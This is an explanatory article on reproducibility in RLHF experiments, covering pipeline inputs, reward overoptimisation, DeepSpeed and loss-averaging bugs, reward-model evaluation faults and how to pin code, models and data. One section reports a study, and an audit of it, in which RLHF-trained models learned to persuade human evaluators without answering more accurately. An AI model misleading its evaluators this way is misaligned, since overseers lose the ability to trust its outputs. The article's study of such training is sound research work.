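# Reproducibility in RLHF Experiments: Pinned Code and Models, Checksums and Cached Generations

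## What must stay the same when two RLHF methods are compared?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using human preference judgments. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they choose, and the language model then trains by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model. Researchers have since proposed many changes to the recipe. To find out whether a change helps, they run the recipe with and without it and compare the results.

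When two RLHF methods are compared, it is hard to keep everything but the method the same, because an experiment uses several models, several datasets and often more than a hundred software packages. A difference in any of them can change the final score and be mistaken for an effect of the new method.

### The pipeline and its inputs

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts from scratch and listed more than 20 details that affect the outcome. Their pipeline is good to follow because most of its inputs are documented.

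Training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained model learns to imitate human-written responses. Software first converts the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, and every step of that conversion must be the same for both methods. The summaries in OpenAI's data had at most 48 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer, but the same summaries have up to 53 with the tokenizer of Pythia, the family of open models that Huang and colleagues used, so a length limit should be reported with its tokenizer. A template puts the forum, title and post into a fixed format and adds a cue to summarise. Models built for conversation have a chat template, which also marks whose turn it is. Many scripts pad short sequences with the same token that marks the end of a text. The training code then ignores that token wherever it occurs, and the model often fails to learn where to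 stop. If this one-line setting differed between two methods, a researcher might wrongly conclude that one method makes models write longer responses.

The preference data must also stay the same. Each item is a pair of responses to one prompt, with a label for the response that an annotator preferred. The data depend on the prompts, the annotators, the policies that wrote the responses (a policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt) and the choice of pairs to hold out for testing. In the Reddit data, the training pairs come from 47 combinations of policies and the validation pairs from 241. Two teams that hold out different batches of labels can report very different accuracies for the same model. The smallest reward model's accuracy was 0.508 on one batch, which is close to chance, and 0.771 on another.

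The reward model usually starts from the SFT model. A new scoring head replaces the output layer and maps the reward-model features, the vector computed for a prompt and response just before the final layer, to a single number. Most researchers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out as follows:

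$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred, $y_l$ is the other response, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The sign $\succ$ means "wins against". The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference in reward into a probability, so a difference of 0 gives 0.5 and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

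Predicted preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of them, and the data cannot determine where the scale's zero lies. Huang and colleagues trained each model with four seeds (a seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator). Across those seeds, the accuracy of the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 0.669 with a standard deviation of 0.003, while its mean reward averaged 0.925 with a standard deviation of 2.386. Raw scores from two separately trained reward models are therefore not comparable. At the end of training, Huang and colleagues shift the scores so that the human-written summaries average 0. The shift also matters in the next stage, where a response without an end marker gets a fixed score of −1, which is a large penalty if ordinary responses score 3 but a bonus if they score −3.

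In policy optimisation the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the weights in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

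where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\rho$ the distribution of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the prompts or responses named beneath it. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed model, usually the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from it: it is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses from $\pi$. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets the price of moving. The exact solution is

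$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

so two runs with different reference policies, reward models or values of $\beta$ generally have different targets, even if their PPO code is identical. Less visible settings count as well. Dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training, makes the log-probabilities change from one pass to the next and the KL penalty unreliable, so Huang and colleagues disable it.

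If a language model judges the outputs, its version and prompt must also stay the same. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose between each generated summary and the human-written reference summary of the same post, and counted how often the generated one won. *AMEL* (2026), a study of language models as judges, warns that providers may update a hosted model without notice if its name carries no date, so the same script can call a different judge a month later.

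| Stage | Inputs that can differ | Values in Huang and colleagues' pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Pretrained weights, demonstrations, tokenizer, template, truncation and padding rules, optimiser settings | Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B; 116,722 demonstrations; learning rate 0.000003; batch size 128 |
| Preference data | Prompts, source policies, annotators, held-out pairs | 92,858 training comparisons |
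| Reward model | Starting weights, initial values of the scoring head, data order, zero point of the scores | SFT model with a random linear head; batch size 64 |
| Policy optimisation | Reward model, reference policy, β, prompts, sampling temperature, length limit, number of generations | β = 0.05; temperature 0.7; 53 tokens; 1,000,000 generations |
| Evaluation | Prompts, reference responses, sampling settings, judge and its prompt | Validation posts; human-written summaries; GPT-3.5 |
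| Every stage | Code, library versions, hardware, numerical precision, seeds | Transformers and DeepSpeed libraries; machines with eight H100 GPUs; 16-bit mixed precision; four seeds |

Library versions should stay the same, even those of general-purpose tools. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026), a study of looped language models, records its environment down to version 3.1.6 of Jinja2, a tool for filling in text templates. The Transformers library uses Jinja2 to render chat templates, so a different version could change the prompts a model receives.

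### Overoptimisation and uncertain rewards

Reward overoptimisation occurs when a further rise in the proxy reward, the score of the learned reward model, lowers the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. Its score was the gold reward, and smaller models trained on 100,000 comparisons it had labelled supplied the proxy. As optimisation went on, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward followed $d(a - b\,d)$ for best-of-n, which samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, and $d(a - b\log d)$ for reinforcement learning. Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and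 did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. Two of the 1B runs by Huang and colleagues show how severe overoptimisation can become. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 and their training reward was higher, but the summaries ran words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 chose them over the reference responses less than 20% of the time.

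A proxy errs partly because it was trained on too few comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70B gold model with proxies of 0.6B to 4B and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Under that law, a hundred times more data raises the useful $K$ by only about 4.6. They optimised with best-of-n and direct reweighting of the policy, so the fit does not yet cover PPO.

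Epistemic uncertainty is the part of the uncertainty about a reward that comes from limited training data. A standard reward model outputs a single number with no estimate of this uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get one: an ensemble of reward models, whose disagreement serves as the estimate, or a Bayesian last layer, which gives a mean and a variance from a single model. Training can then use $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2$ in place of the reward $r$, where $\mu$ is the mean reward, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With five ensemble members, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%, so the seeds of the reward models matter as well as those of the policy. Two uncertainty methods that feed different rewards into training also produce different policies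 and different responses, which is the reason for scoring them on matched generations, meaning one fixed set of prompts and responses.

### Repetition, confirmation and fairness

People who call an RLHF experiment reproducible may mean that they can repeat a run bit for bit, that a new run supports the same conclusion, or that the comparison between methods was fair. An experiment can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

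Bitwise repetition means that the same code on the same inputs produces the same bytes. It helps with debugging, and an exact match is good evidence that nobody changed an input without noticing. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) aims for it with fixed seeds, restricted GPU operations and a description of the set-up in its reproducibility statement. The standard is so strict that a difference far too small to change the conclusion of a comparison can break the match, such as the shift of about 0.0005 in the average score of a 6.9B reward model when Huang and colleagues padded prompts on the left instead of the right.

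Confirming a conclusion in a new run takes more than a fixed seed. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) argue in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* that a finding can be unreproducible even when the methods behind it are perfectly reproducible. They trained ten image classifier designs with ten seeds each. The ranking of the designs changed from seed to seed on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but was steadier on the harder CIFAR100. A researcher who fixes one seed will get the same MNIST ranking every time, but that ranking may not hold for other seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of reproducibility. Methods reproducibility means that the original code gives the same results, results reproducibility means that a reimplementation gives statistically similar values, and inferential reproducibility means that a different set-up leads to the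 same conclusion.

A fair comparison shows whether the methods themselves caused the difference in results. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers and put choosing between competing models in a separate category from repeating or replicating a result. It was the largest category, with 19.8% of the papers. One of the review's cautionary cases comes from metric learning, which trains models to measure similarity. Papers introduced new methods along with new network layers and optimisers, which made the methods' gains look larger than they were. Rerunning the original code would not have revealed the problem, because it would have reproduced the same results.

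Two methods can be compared fairly even when their runs can't be repeated exactly. Suppose a team compares method A, which trains on the mean reward of an ensemble, with method B, which subtracts a variance penalty. Both use the same SFT weights, ensemble, prompts, length limit, judge and tuning budget. Some GPU operations vary slightly between runs, so the team can't repeat a run exactly and instead trains each method with four seeds. A beats the reference responses in 58, 59, 61 and 62% of cases, and B in 65, 66, 66 and 67%. If the methods were equally good, B's runs would take all four top places once in 70 times. A rerun might change a 61 to a 60, but B would still rank higher. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) takes this approach. Its environment fixes the versions of 129 packages and a checksum identifies its data, but it doesn't claim bit-for-bit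 repetition and looks for effects that are consistent across three seeds per arm.

Suppose a second team makes every operation deterministic, fixes the seed, and gets 60% for A and 66% for B on every rerun. A's configuration file limits responses to 53 tokens and B's to 106, so B may score higher only because the judge favours longer summaries. This is plausible because Huang and colleagues found that an optional rescaling of the rewards made summaries shorter and lowered how often the judge chose them. Repeating the same runs cannot show whether the difference comes from the variance penalty or the length limit.

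Two runs can share weights, prompts and a judge, but a learning rate that suits one method may hurt another, so for such settings both methods should get the same tuning effort rather than the same value. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) calls for a fair tuning budget for baselines for this reason. Sharing settings does not always distort a comparison, though. Bouthillier and colleagues compared classifier designs using settings borrowed from one family of classifiers, and again using settings tuned for each design on an equal budget, and the designs' scores overlapped to a similar degree in both cases.

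Huang and colleagues faced this problem when they compared an ordinary reward model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They kept the data order, learning rate and batch size identical, and DPO predicted held-out preferences less accurately than the reward model at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. But DPO needs a value for β, which they set to 0.05 to match their PPO runs. The finding is well supported at that value, but testing whether it holds for DPO in general would require a search over β and an equal number of trials for the reward model's own settings.

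## How much can unnoticed differences in code change a result?

Unnoticed faults in code have changed benchmark scores by several points, and in one case they changed the outcome of comparisons across a series of papers. Researchers can match a learning rate or a value of β across two methods because both appear in a configuration file, but it is harder to match a fault that nobody knows about.

### A gradient bug in DeepSpeed

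Researchers usually train language models to solve maths problems in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on solutions written by a stronger model, and reinforcement learning then rewards it when a program finds its final answer correct. Mixed-policy methods combine the two signals in one stage, for instance by placing expert solutions among the model's own attempts. Several papers reported that this works better than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the reported advantage to two software bugs that had weakened the SFT baselines.

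The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models on many GPUs. One SFT update in these experiments uses 64 examples, each with a solution of up to 8,192 tokens, which is often more than the GPUs can hold at once. The software therefore splits the batch into micro-batches. It computes a gradient for each one, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, and accumulates the gradients before it updates the weights once. With $k$ micro-batches of equal size and gradients $g_1, \dots, g_k$, the update should use

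$$g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i$$

The optimizer is the part of the program that turns this gradient into new weights. The usual choice, Adam, stores two running averages for every weight, which takes a lot of memory. DeepSpeed can move this work to the CPU and the computer's main memory, an option called CPU offloading. The gradients then have to travel from the GPU to the CPU, and the bug was in that transfer. With four micro-batches per update, it worked as follows:

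1. The GPU computed the gradient of the first micro-batch, and the code copied it to the CPU.
2. The GPU computed the other three gradients and added them to its own total correctly, but the code did not copy the new total.
3. The optimizer updated the weights using the copy on the CPU, which contained only the first gradient.

The update used $g_1/k$ instead of $g$, so three quarters of the examples had no effect on the weights, but training continued without an error message. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels a constant factor such as $1/k$, so the missing examples probably did more harm than the smaller gradient.

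The instruction that copied the gradients was in a branch that ran only when the micro-batch counter was 0. DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, a September 2024 change, put it there while fixing a different accumulation fault, in which the counter ran from 1 to 4 during the first update and from 0 to 3 during every later one. Someone commenting on that change pointed out the new problem, according to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, the patch that Limozin eventually contributed. The patch makes the instruction run after every micro-batch.

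The bug affected every framework that combined an offloaded optimizer with stage 1 or 2 of ZeRO, DeepSpeed's system for dividing training data structures between GPUs. Limozin and colleagues name OpenRLHF, TRL and Llama-Factory, all widely used for training language models. The framework verl was unaffected because it does not use DeepSpeed. In the published comparisons, the mixed-policy methods ran in verl while the affected SFT baselines ran in OpenRLHF or, apparently, Llama-Factory, so the bug lowered only the baselines' results.

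The other bug concerned the average loss. SFT should average the loss over all response tokens in a batch, but OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl averaged within each mini-batch first and then averaged the results:

$$\frac{\sum_j S_j}{\sum_j n_j} \quad\text{(correct)} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{S_j}{n_j} \quad\text{(faulty)}$$

Here $S_j$ is the summed loss of mini-batch $j$, $n_j$ is its number of response tokens and $m$ is the number of mini-batches. Suppose one mini-batch has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1 and another has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2. The correct formula gives 1.09 and the faulty one gives 1.5, because it counts each token in the short mini-batch ten times as much as each token in the long one. The frameworks took this code from pretraining, where the two formulas agree because software packs texts so that every mini-batch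 has the same number of tokens.

### How the comparison changed

Limozin and colleagues trained the SFT baseline in OpenRLHF with neither, either, or both bugs fixed, using three seeds for each setup. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose pretraining included a lot of mathematics. The average score over six benchmarks was 48.3 with both bugs, 49.1 with only the loss fixed, 53.4 with only the optimizer fixed, and 54.0 with both fixed. A separate implementation in verl reached 53.8. The standard deviations between seeds were at most 0.9, so the optimizer bug's effect of about 5 points is well established. The loss bug's effect of 0.6 to 0.8 points is within the range of seed variation, although fixing it made the training loss visibly steadier.

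The table compares these baselines with five mixed-policy methods. The first column of scores uses the same six benchmarks in every row. Its averages for the mixed-policy methods and for SFT followed by reinforcement learning are calculated from the individual scores that Limozin and colleagues list.

| Method | How it uses expert solutions | Six benchmarks, Qwen | Maths only, Qwen | Maths only, Llama |
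|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with both bugs | Imitation | 48.3 | – | – |
| SFT with both fixes | Imitation | 54.0 | – | – |
| SFT in verl | Imitation | 53.8 | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | Imitation first, then the model's own attempts | 58.9 | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | Mixes them with the model's own attempts | 52.7 | 50.1 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | Alternates between SFT and reinforcement learning | 52.6 | 48.8 (rerun) | 15.6 |
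| SRFT | Optimises both losses on every batch | 55.9 | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | Gives the model the start of a solution to continue | 53.8 | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| HPT | Switches to SFT when all the model's attempts fail | 53.8 | 52.7 | 21.5 |

Fixing the bugs moved SFT alone from below all five methods to above four of them, though two of those leads are only 0.2 points and it still trails SRFT. The full pipeline, which adds reinforcement learning after a correct SFT stage, beats all five on the maths benchmarks, but SRFT leads it by 62.5 to 59.9 on three benchmarks outside mathematics. Limozin and colleagues also cut the reinforcement learning from 500 steps to 50. This shorter pipeline needed about 45% less computation than LUFFY and still averaged 55.6 on the maths benchmarks.

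SRFT's own baseline was weak because it was poorly tuned. Its developers trained it with a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used, twice the batch size and a different schedule. When Limozin and colleagues repeated those settings in verl, the average fell from 53.8 to 48.3, almost as large a drop as both bugs caused together.

The lead over the best mixed-policy method is even larger for Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, at 22.2 points, but this figure does not isolate the effect of the bugs. The Llama comparison includes no baseline with the bugs left in, and the scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT come from their own papers, which used a simpler prompt template. The simpler template may also be a consequence of the bug. Earlier papers used it because Llama seemed unable to follow the full instructions, but Limozin and colleagues found that the model followed them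 without trouble after correct SFT.

Their reruns of LUFFY and ReLIFT used one seed each, and LUFFY scored 3.8 points lower on the maths benchmarks than its developers had reported. The main conclusion does not depend on those reruns, since the repaired pipeline also beats the higher published score. Mixed-policy training might still help a model that has first gone through correct SFT, but nobody in this series had tested that.

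These results come from training in which a program checks the answers, rather than from preference-based RLHF, where a reward model learns from human choices. The same faulty code would affect preference-based RLHF too. DeepSpeed accumulates gradients in the same way whatever the loss, so a reward model trained with the same offloading settings would also lose micro-batches. A bug in SFT also affects RLHF through the reference policy, even if every later stage is correct.

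### One reward model, several scores

Faults in evaluation code can change a result even when the model stays the same. RewardBench, an open-source toolkit for testing reward models, measures how often a model gives the higher score to the response that a dataset marks as preferred. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports that a user tested one 7-billion-parameter reward model three times on the same data, changing only the batch size, and got 0.429, 0.476 and 0.480 with batch sizes of 1, 2 and 3. Batch size is the number of texts the model processes together, and it should not affect the score of any text. The lowest and highest results differ by about 50 of the 985 response pairs.

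The developers investigated and found several faults, most of them outside their own code and some in other reward models:

- A model built on DeBERTa, an older architecture, gave five identical copies of a text five different scores, from −1.98 to −2.74. Another architecture gave all five copies the same score. The software library that ran the DeBERTa model gave no warning.
- In one case the tokenizer cut off the end of long texts and did not add the end marker. The software reads the reward at that marker, so without it the reward comes from the wrong position.
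- Many public reward models had the wrong number of outputs. The library's standard class for such models produces one score per category, and an ordinary reward model should have only one.
- The user had run the model on raw text without its chat template.

A reward can change a lot depending on which token the code reads it from. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model's output for one summary was 0.65 at the end marker, 0.24 one token earlier and −1.83 two tokens earlier. Only the value at the marker is meaningful, because training never adjusts the others.

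The RewardBench developers then turned off truncation, padded the texts on the left and used the correct template. The reward model scored between 0.452 and 0.461 at four batch sizes, so the spread fell from 5.1 points to 0.9. They attribute the remaining spread to small numerical differences inside the models and consider an error of 1–3% unavoidable. They also suspect that a reward model is more stable when it separates preferred from rejected responses by a wide margin, but their results give this little support. A strong model with an average margin of 2.6 varied by 1.1 points across batch sizes, and a weaker one with a margin of 0.8 varied by 1.0. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one reward model is better than another if their developers used different batch sizes or templates.

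### Missing inputs in a study of misleading models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, reported that ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators without making them better at the task, although nobody had trained them to deceive. The experiments covered programming problems and questions about long stories, and included real human evaluators. A group that wanted to extend the work began by rerunning the paper's code, and published its audit, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in ICLR Blogposts in 2026.

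The rerun reproduced the original finding that the proxy reward rose during training while answer accuracy fell slightly. But the auditors noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then tested the SFT model that the original authors had released, and it chose B 88.5% of the time. They found these figures odd, so they read the code closely.

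In the story task, the policy receives a story, a question and two possible answers, and has to choose one and argue for it. The code gave the reward model the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story, so the reward model could score how convincing an argument sounded but could not check it. The code also cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens. The auditors used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to answer the questions, and for 86–88% of examples they did not. With so little information, the policy could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to argue persuasively. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens.

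To test whether these faults mattered, the auditors trained a new policy on the story task. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

This result shows that the original finding is fragile, but not exactly why. When the auditors kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning step but removed the full story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy. But the proxy reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy. This conflicts with the auditors' summary, which attributes the original pattern entirely to the missing information. The change of model or prompt must also have contributed. The auditors tested one of the three settings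 in simulation and did not repeat the human study. Each run needed eight A100 GPUs for about three days, which limited them to a few runs.

The original authors replied that the limits were deliberate. They said that human evaluators often lack the time to read a long source, and that judges in earlier research on debate between models had not seen the full text either. They also noted that truncation is common in reinforcement learning frameworks, and they stood by their description of the deception as unintended. The auditors answered that the judges in the earlier research had other aids, and that the paper mentioned neither the missing story nor the truncation. The audit in ICLR Blogposts has the stronger case on this last point. Training with a poorly informed judge is reasonable to study, but readers took the result as evidence about ordinary RLHF, and they could not have known about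 the restriction without reading the code. The auditors still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

### Rebuilding a pipeline from its details

By 2024, work on the summarisation pipeline had shown that a paper can leave out much of an RLHF method. Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's paper, part of its code and a released model, and the three did not always agree. The paper gives the scale of the reward head's initial random weights as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the number of reward-model features, but the code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, which is about 45 times as large when there are 2,048 features. A team working from the paper alone would have started training with much smaller reward-head weights without knowing it.

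They had to infer other details. The paper reports one million training episodes, but the dataset has only 116,722 posts, so they concluded that OpenAI had reshuffled and reused the posts about eight and a half times. They also inferred that OpenAI probably gave a fixed penalty to any response without an end marker, because every summary from the released model ended properly within the length limit. Posts that were too long lost their last paragraph instead of stopping mid-sentence, a much gentler truncation than the one in the story task.

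Some details matter because PPO's mathematics depends on them. PPO uses the ratio of a response's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio should be exactly 1 before the first update, but dropout changes it at random, which is a second reason to switch dropout off. PPO also trains a value model to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. Huang and colleagues start this model from the reward model's weights so that its first predictions are not arbitrary.

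Their list does not rank the details by importance, because they ran few experiments with and without a given detail. They did test reward whitening, the optional rescaling that made the judge choose the summaries less often. When they compared summaries of similar length, the models performed about equally well with and without it. The judge had chosen the summaries less often mainly because whitening made them shorter.

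Huang and colleagues also released the weights and logs for all four seeds at every model size, including the two 1B policies that failed through overoptimisation. A study with a single seed could have reported either a working 1B policy or a broken one. The 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% for the 2.8B models and 77% for the 6.9B models. This low agreement may have contributed to the failures, though nobody tested the connection.

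### Pinned bugs and independent implementations

Pinning a commit fixes the exact version of the code that a run uses, including any bugs. A team that pinned DeepSpeed 0.18.9 and offloaded its optimizer would have lost the same micro-batches in every rerun and obtained the same low baseline each time.

Upgrading to the latest version is not a reliable remedy, because new versions can bring new faults, as the September 2024 repair did. Developers have since found further accumulation errors in DeepSpeed. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* repairs a case in which only the last of several gradients survived, and DeepSpeed's *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation* one in which part of the gradient had the wrong scale. Another report on DeepSpeed describes a setting in which the last micro-batch misses the averaging across GPUs. The resulting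 error is a fraction

$$\frac{W-1}{W}\cdot\frac{1}{k}$$

of the gradient for each update, where $W$ is the number of GPUs and $k$ the number of micro-batches. With eight GPUs and four micro-batches that is about 22%. Two teams with the same total batch size could get different training curves simply because one had GPUs with more memory and needed fewer micro-batches.

An independent implementation exposed the optimizer bug. OpenRLHF and verl should have performed the same SFT but got different results. Limozin and colleagues could then compare the gradients and losses, find the faulty line in the recorded version and check that the repaired code matched both verl and DeepSpeed without offloading. Such a comparison works only if the implementations are independent in the relevant part. OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early verl all averaged the loss in the same faulty way, so agreement between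 them would not have shown that the loss was correct. Varying something that should make no difference, as the RewardBench user did with the batch size, can also expose a fault, without a second implementation.

Once someone has found a bug, a precise record of the code and settings shows which earlier results it affects. Huang and colleagues used DeepSpeed with ZeRO stage 2, the setting in which the optimizer bug occurs, but they state that they moved only the reference policy and the reward model to the CPU. Neither model is trained during PPO, so the bug could not have affected that stage. This kind of check is impossible for two of the five mixed-policy methods. ReLIFT's developers used Llama-Factory but have not released their SFT configuration, and HPT's paper does not describe its SFT settings, so Limozin and colleagues had to assume that both baselines contained the bugs.

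## How are code, models and data pinned, and where do pins fail?

Pinning an input means referring to it by a name that can only identify one version. Git, the version control system most researchers use for code, provides such names, and Hugging Face, where most developers of open models publish them, uses Git for weights and datasets. Pins usually fail because they cover less than the researcher thinks.

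### Commits, branches and tags

A hash is a short value that a program computes from data so that any change to the data almost certainly changes the value. Git hashes the contents of every file. For each folder, it hashes a list of the names and hashes of the files inside. A commit contains the hash of the top folder, the hash of the previous commit, the author, the date and a message. Git hashes all of this to produce the commit hash, which normally has 40 hexadecimal digits.

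If someone changes β from 0.05 to 0.5 in one configuration file, the file's hash changes. Its folder's hash then changes too, because it is computed from a list that includes the file's hash, and so on up to the commit. The commit hash therefore identifies every file in the repository and, through the previous commit's hash, the history behind them. Cryptographers have constructed different files with the same SHA-1 hash, the kind Git normally uses, but this doesn't happen by accident.

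Git branches and tags are names for commits, and both can change which commit they point to. A branch such as "main" moves whenever someone adds a commit to it. Developers by convention leave a tag such as "v1.0" in place, but anyone with the right permissions can delete it and create it again at another commit. A script that fetches "main" or "v1.0" may therefore get different code next month. Tags are still convenient for readers, and a paper can give both the tag and the commit hash. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) tests whether a model's uncertainty during step-by-step reasoning predicts a correct answer. It gives a tag, a commit and a checksum for the analysis plan, so a reader could tell if the tag had moved.

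If the owner deletes a repository, a commit hash can no longer be used to retrieve the code from it, so a team that depends on a commit should keep its own copy. The hash also doesn't cover any edits the researcher had not committed when the run started.

### Loading a model from "main" or from a commit

Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository. Weight files are too large for Git to handle well, so the repository holds a small pointer file with the checksum of each one, and the commit hash covers the weights through these pointers. The Transformers library loads a model with a function called `from_pretrained`:

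```python
# the latest commit on main
AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("org/policy")

# one fixed commit; SHA holds all 40 digits
AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("org/policy", revision=SHA)

# the tokenizer needs its own pin
AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("org/policy", revision=SHA)
```

The first call asks for "main" because that is the default. A reply in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, traces through the library's code what happens next:

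1. The loader requests the configuration file from "main" and learns which commit "main" currently points to. Call it commit A.
2. It keeps the file in a local cache, in a folder named after commit A. A separate entry in the cache records that "main" means A.
3. When it needs the weights, it first looks in the cache for a copy from commit A.
4. If there is no such copy, it downloads the weights, but this request asks for "main" again and not for A.

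If the owner moves "main" to a new commit B between the first and last steps, the program combines the configuration from A with the weights from B. The mismatch may cause an error or go unnoticed. The function `snapshot_download` instead looks up the branch once and takes every file from that commit. The thread is one user's reading of the code, and other versions of the library may behave differently.

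A model update is more likely to fall between two training runs than in the middle of a download. For example, if a team trains method A in March, the owner updates the model in April, and the team trains method B in May, the two methods use different versions of the model. Two machines can also load different versions on the same day, because an offline machine uses the last commit its cache recorded for "main", while a connected machine gets the newest one. A full commit hash prevents these problems because every request names the same commit.

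The tokenizer is easy to forget because a separate call loads it. A script that pins the policy but not the tokenizer combines fixed weights with whatever tokenizer "main" contains that day.

The name of the repository matters as much as the hash. Cochran's study and Schwarz's *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which examines detectors for harmful requests, both list Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 at a revision starting with c170c708, so a reader can see that these unrelated studies used the same weights. Both also tested a model labelled Llama 3.1 8B or something close to it. Cochran loaded Meta's own release, but Schwarz loaded a community variant that its publisher had altered to change when it refuses requests. Schwarz states this clearly, but a reader who compared only the labels in the papers' tables would miss it.

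### Datasets, templates, packages and containers

Datasets on Hugging Face have commits too, and the loading function accepts a revision. The commit pins the files but not later processing, such as filtering, shuffling or holding out examples. A team can pin the result of those steps by saving the processed examples, or an ordered list of their identifiers, and recording a checksum. Papers often pin datasets less carefully than models. Cochran gives a revision for each of the four models but identifies the two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, only by repository. If an owner later corrected some of the answers, readers could not tell from the paper alone which version was used.

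The chat template is normally among the tokenizer's files, so pinning the tokenizer's revision pins the template too. The template can change while the weights stay the same. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) mentions such a change to Magicoder-DS-6.7B, a model for writing code, in March 2024. Even a pinned template can produce a different prompt each day. Llama 3.2's template, for example, inserts the current date unless the caller supplies one. A team can guard against this by setting the date itself and keeping a checksum of a few finished prompts.

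A package requirement such as "version 4.40 or later" lets the installer choose a newer version each time. A lock file lists the exact version of every package, including the packages that other packages need, and usually a checksum for each download. Python's installer can then reject any file that does not match its checksum.

A container image bundles the packages with the system software beneath them. Its digest, a SHA-256 hash that covers the image's contents, is a fixed identifier, unlike its tag, often "latest", which can move in the same way as a Git tag. Building from the same recipe twice may give different images, because the build downloads whatever packages are current. The digest of the finished image is therefore a better record than the recipe. The team has to record the GPU and its driver separately, because the image contains neither and both can affect a model's outputs.

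### What a checksum proves

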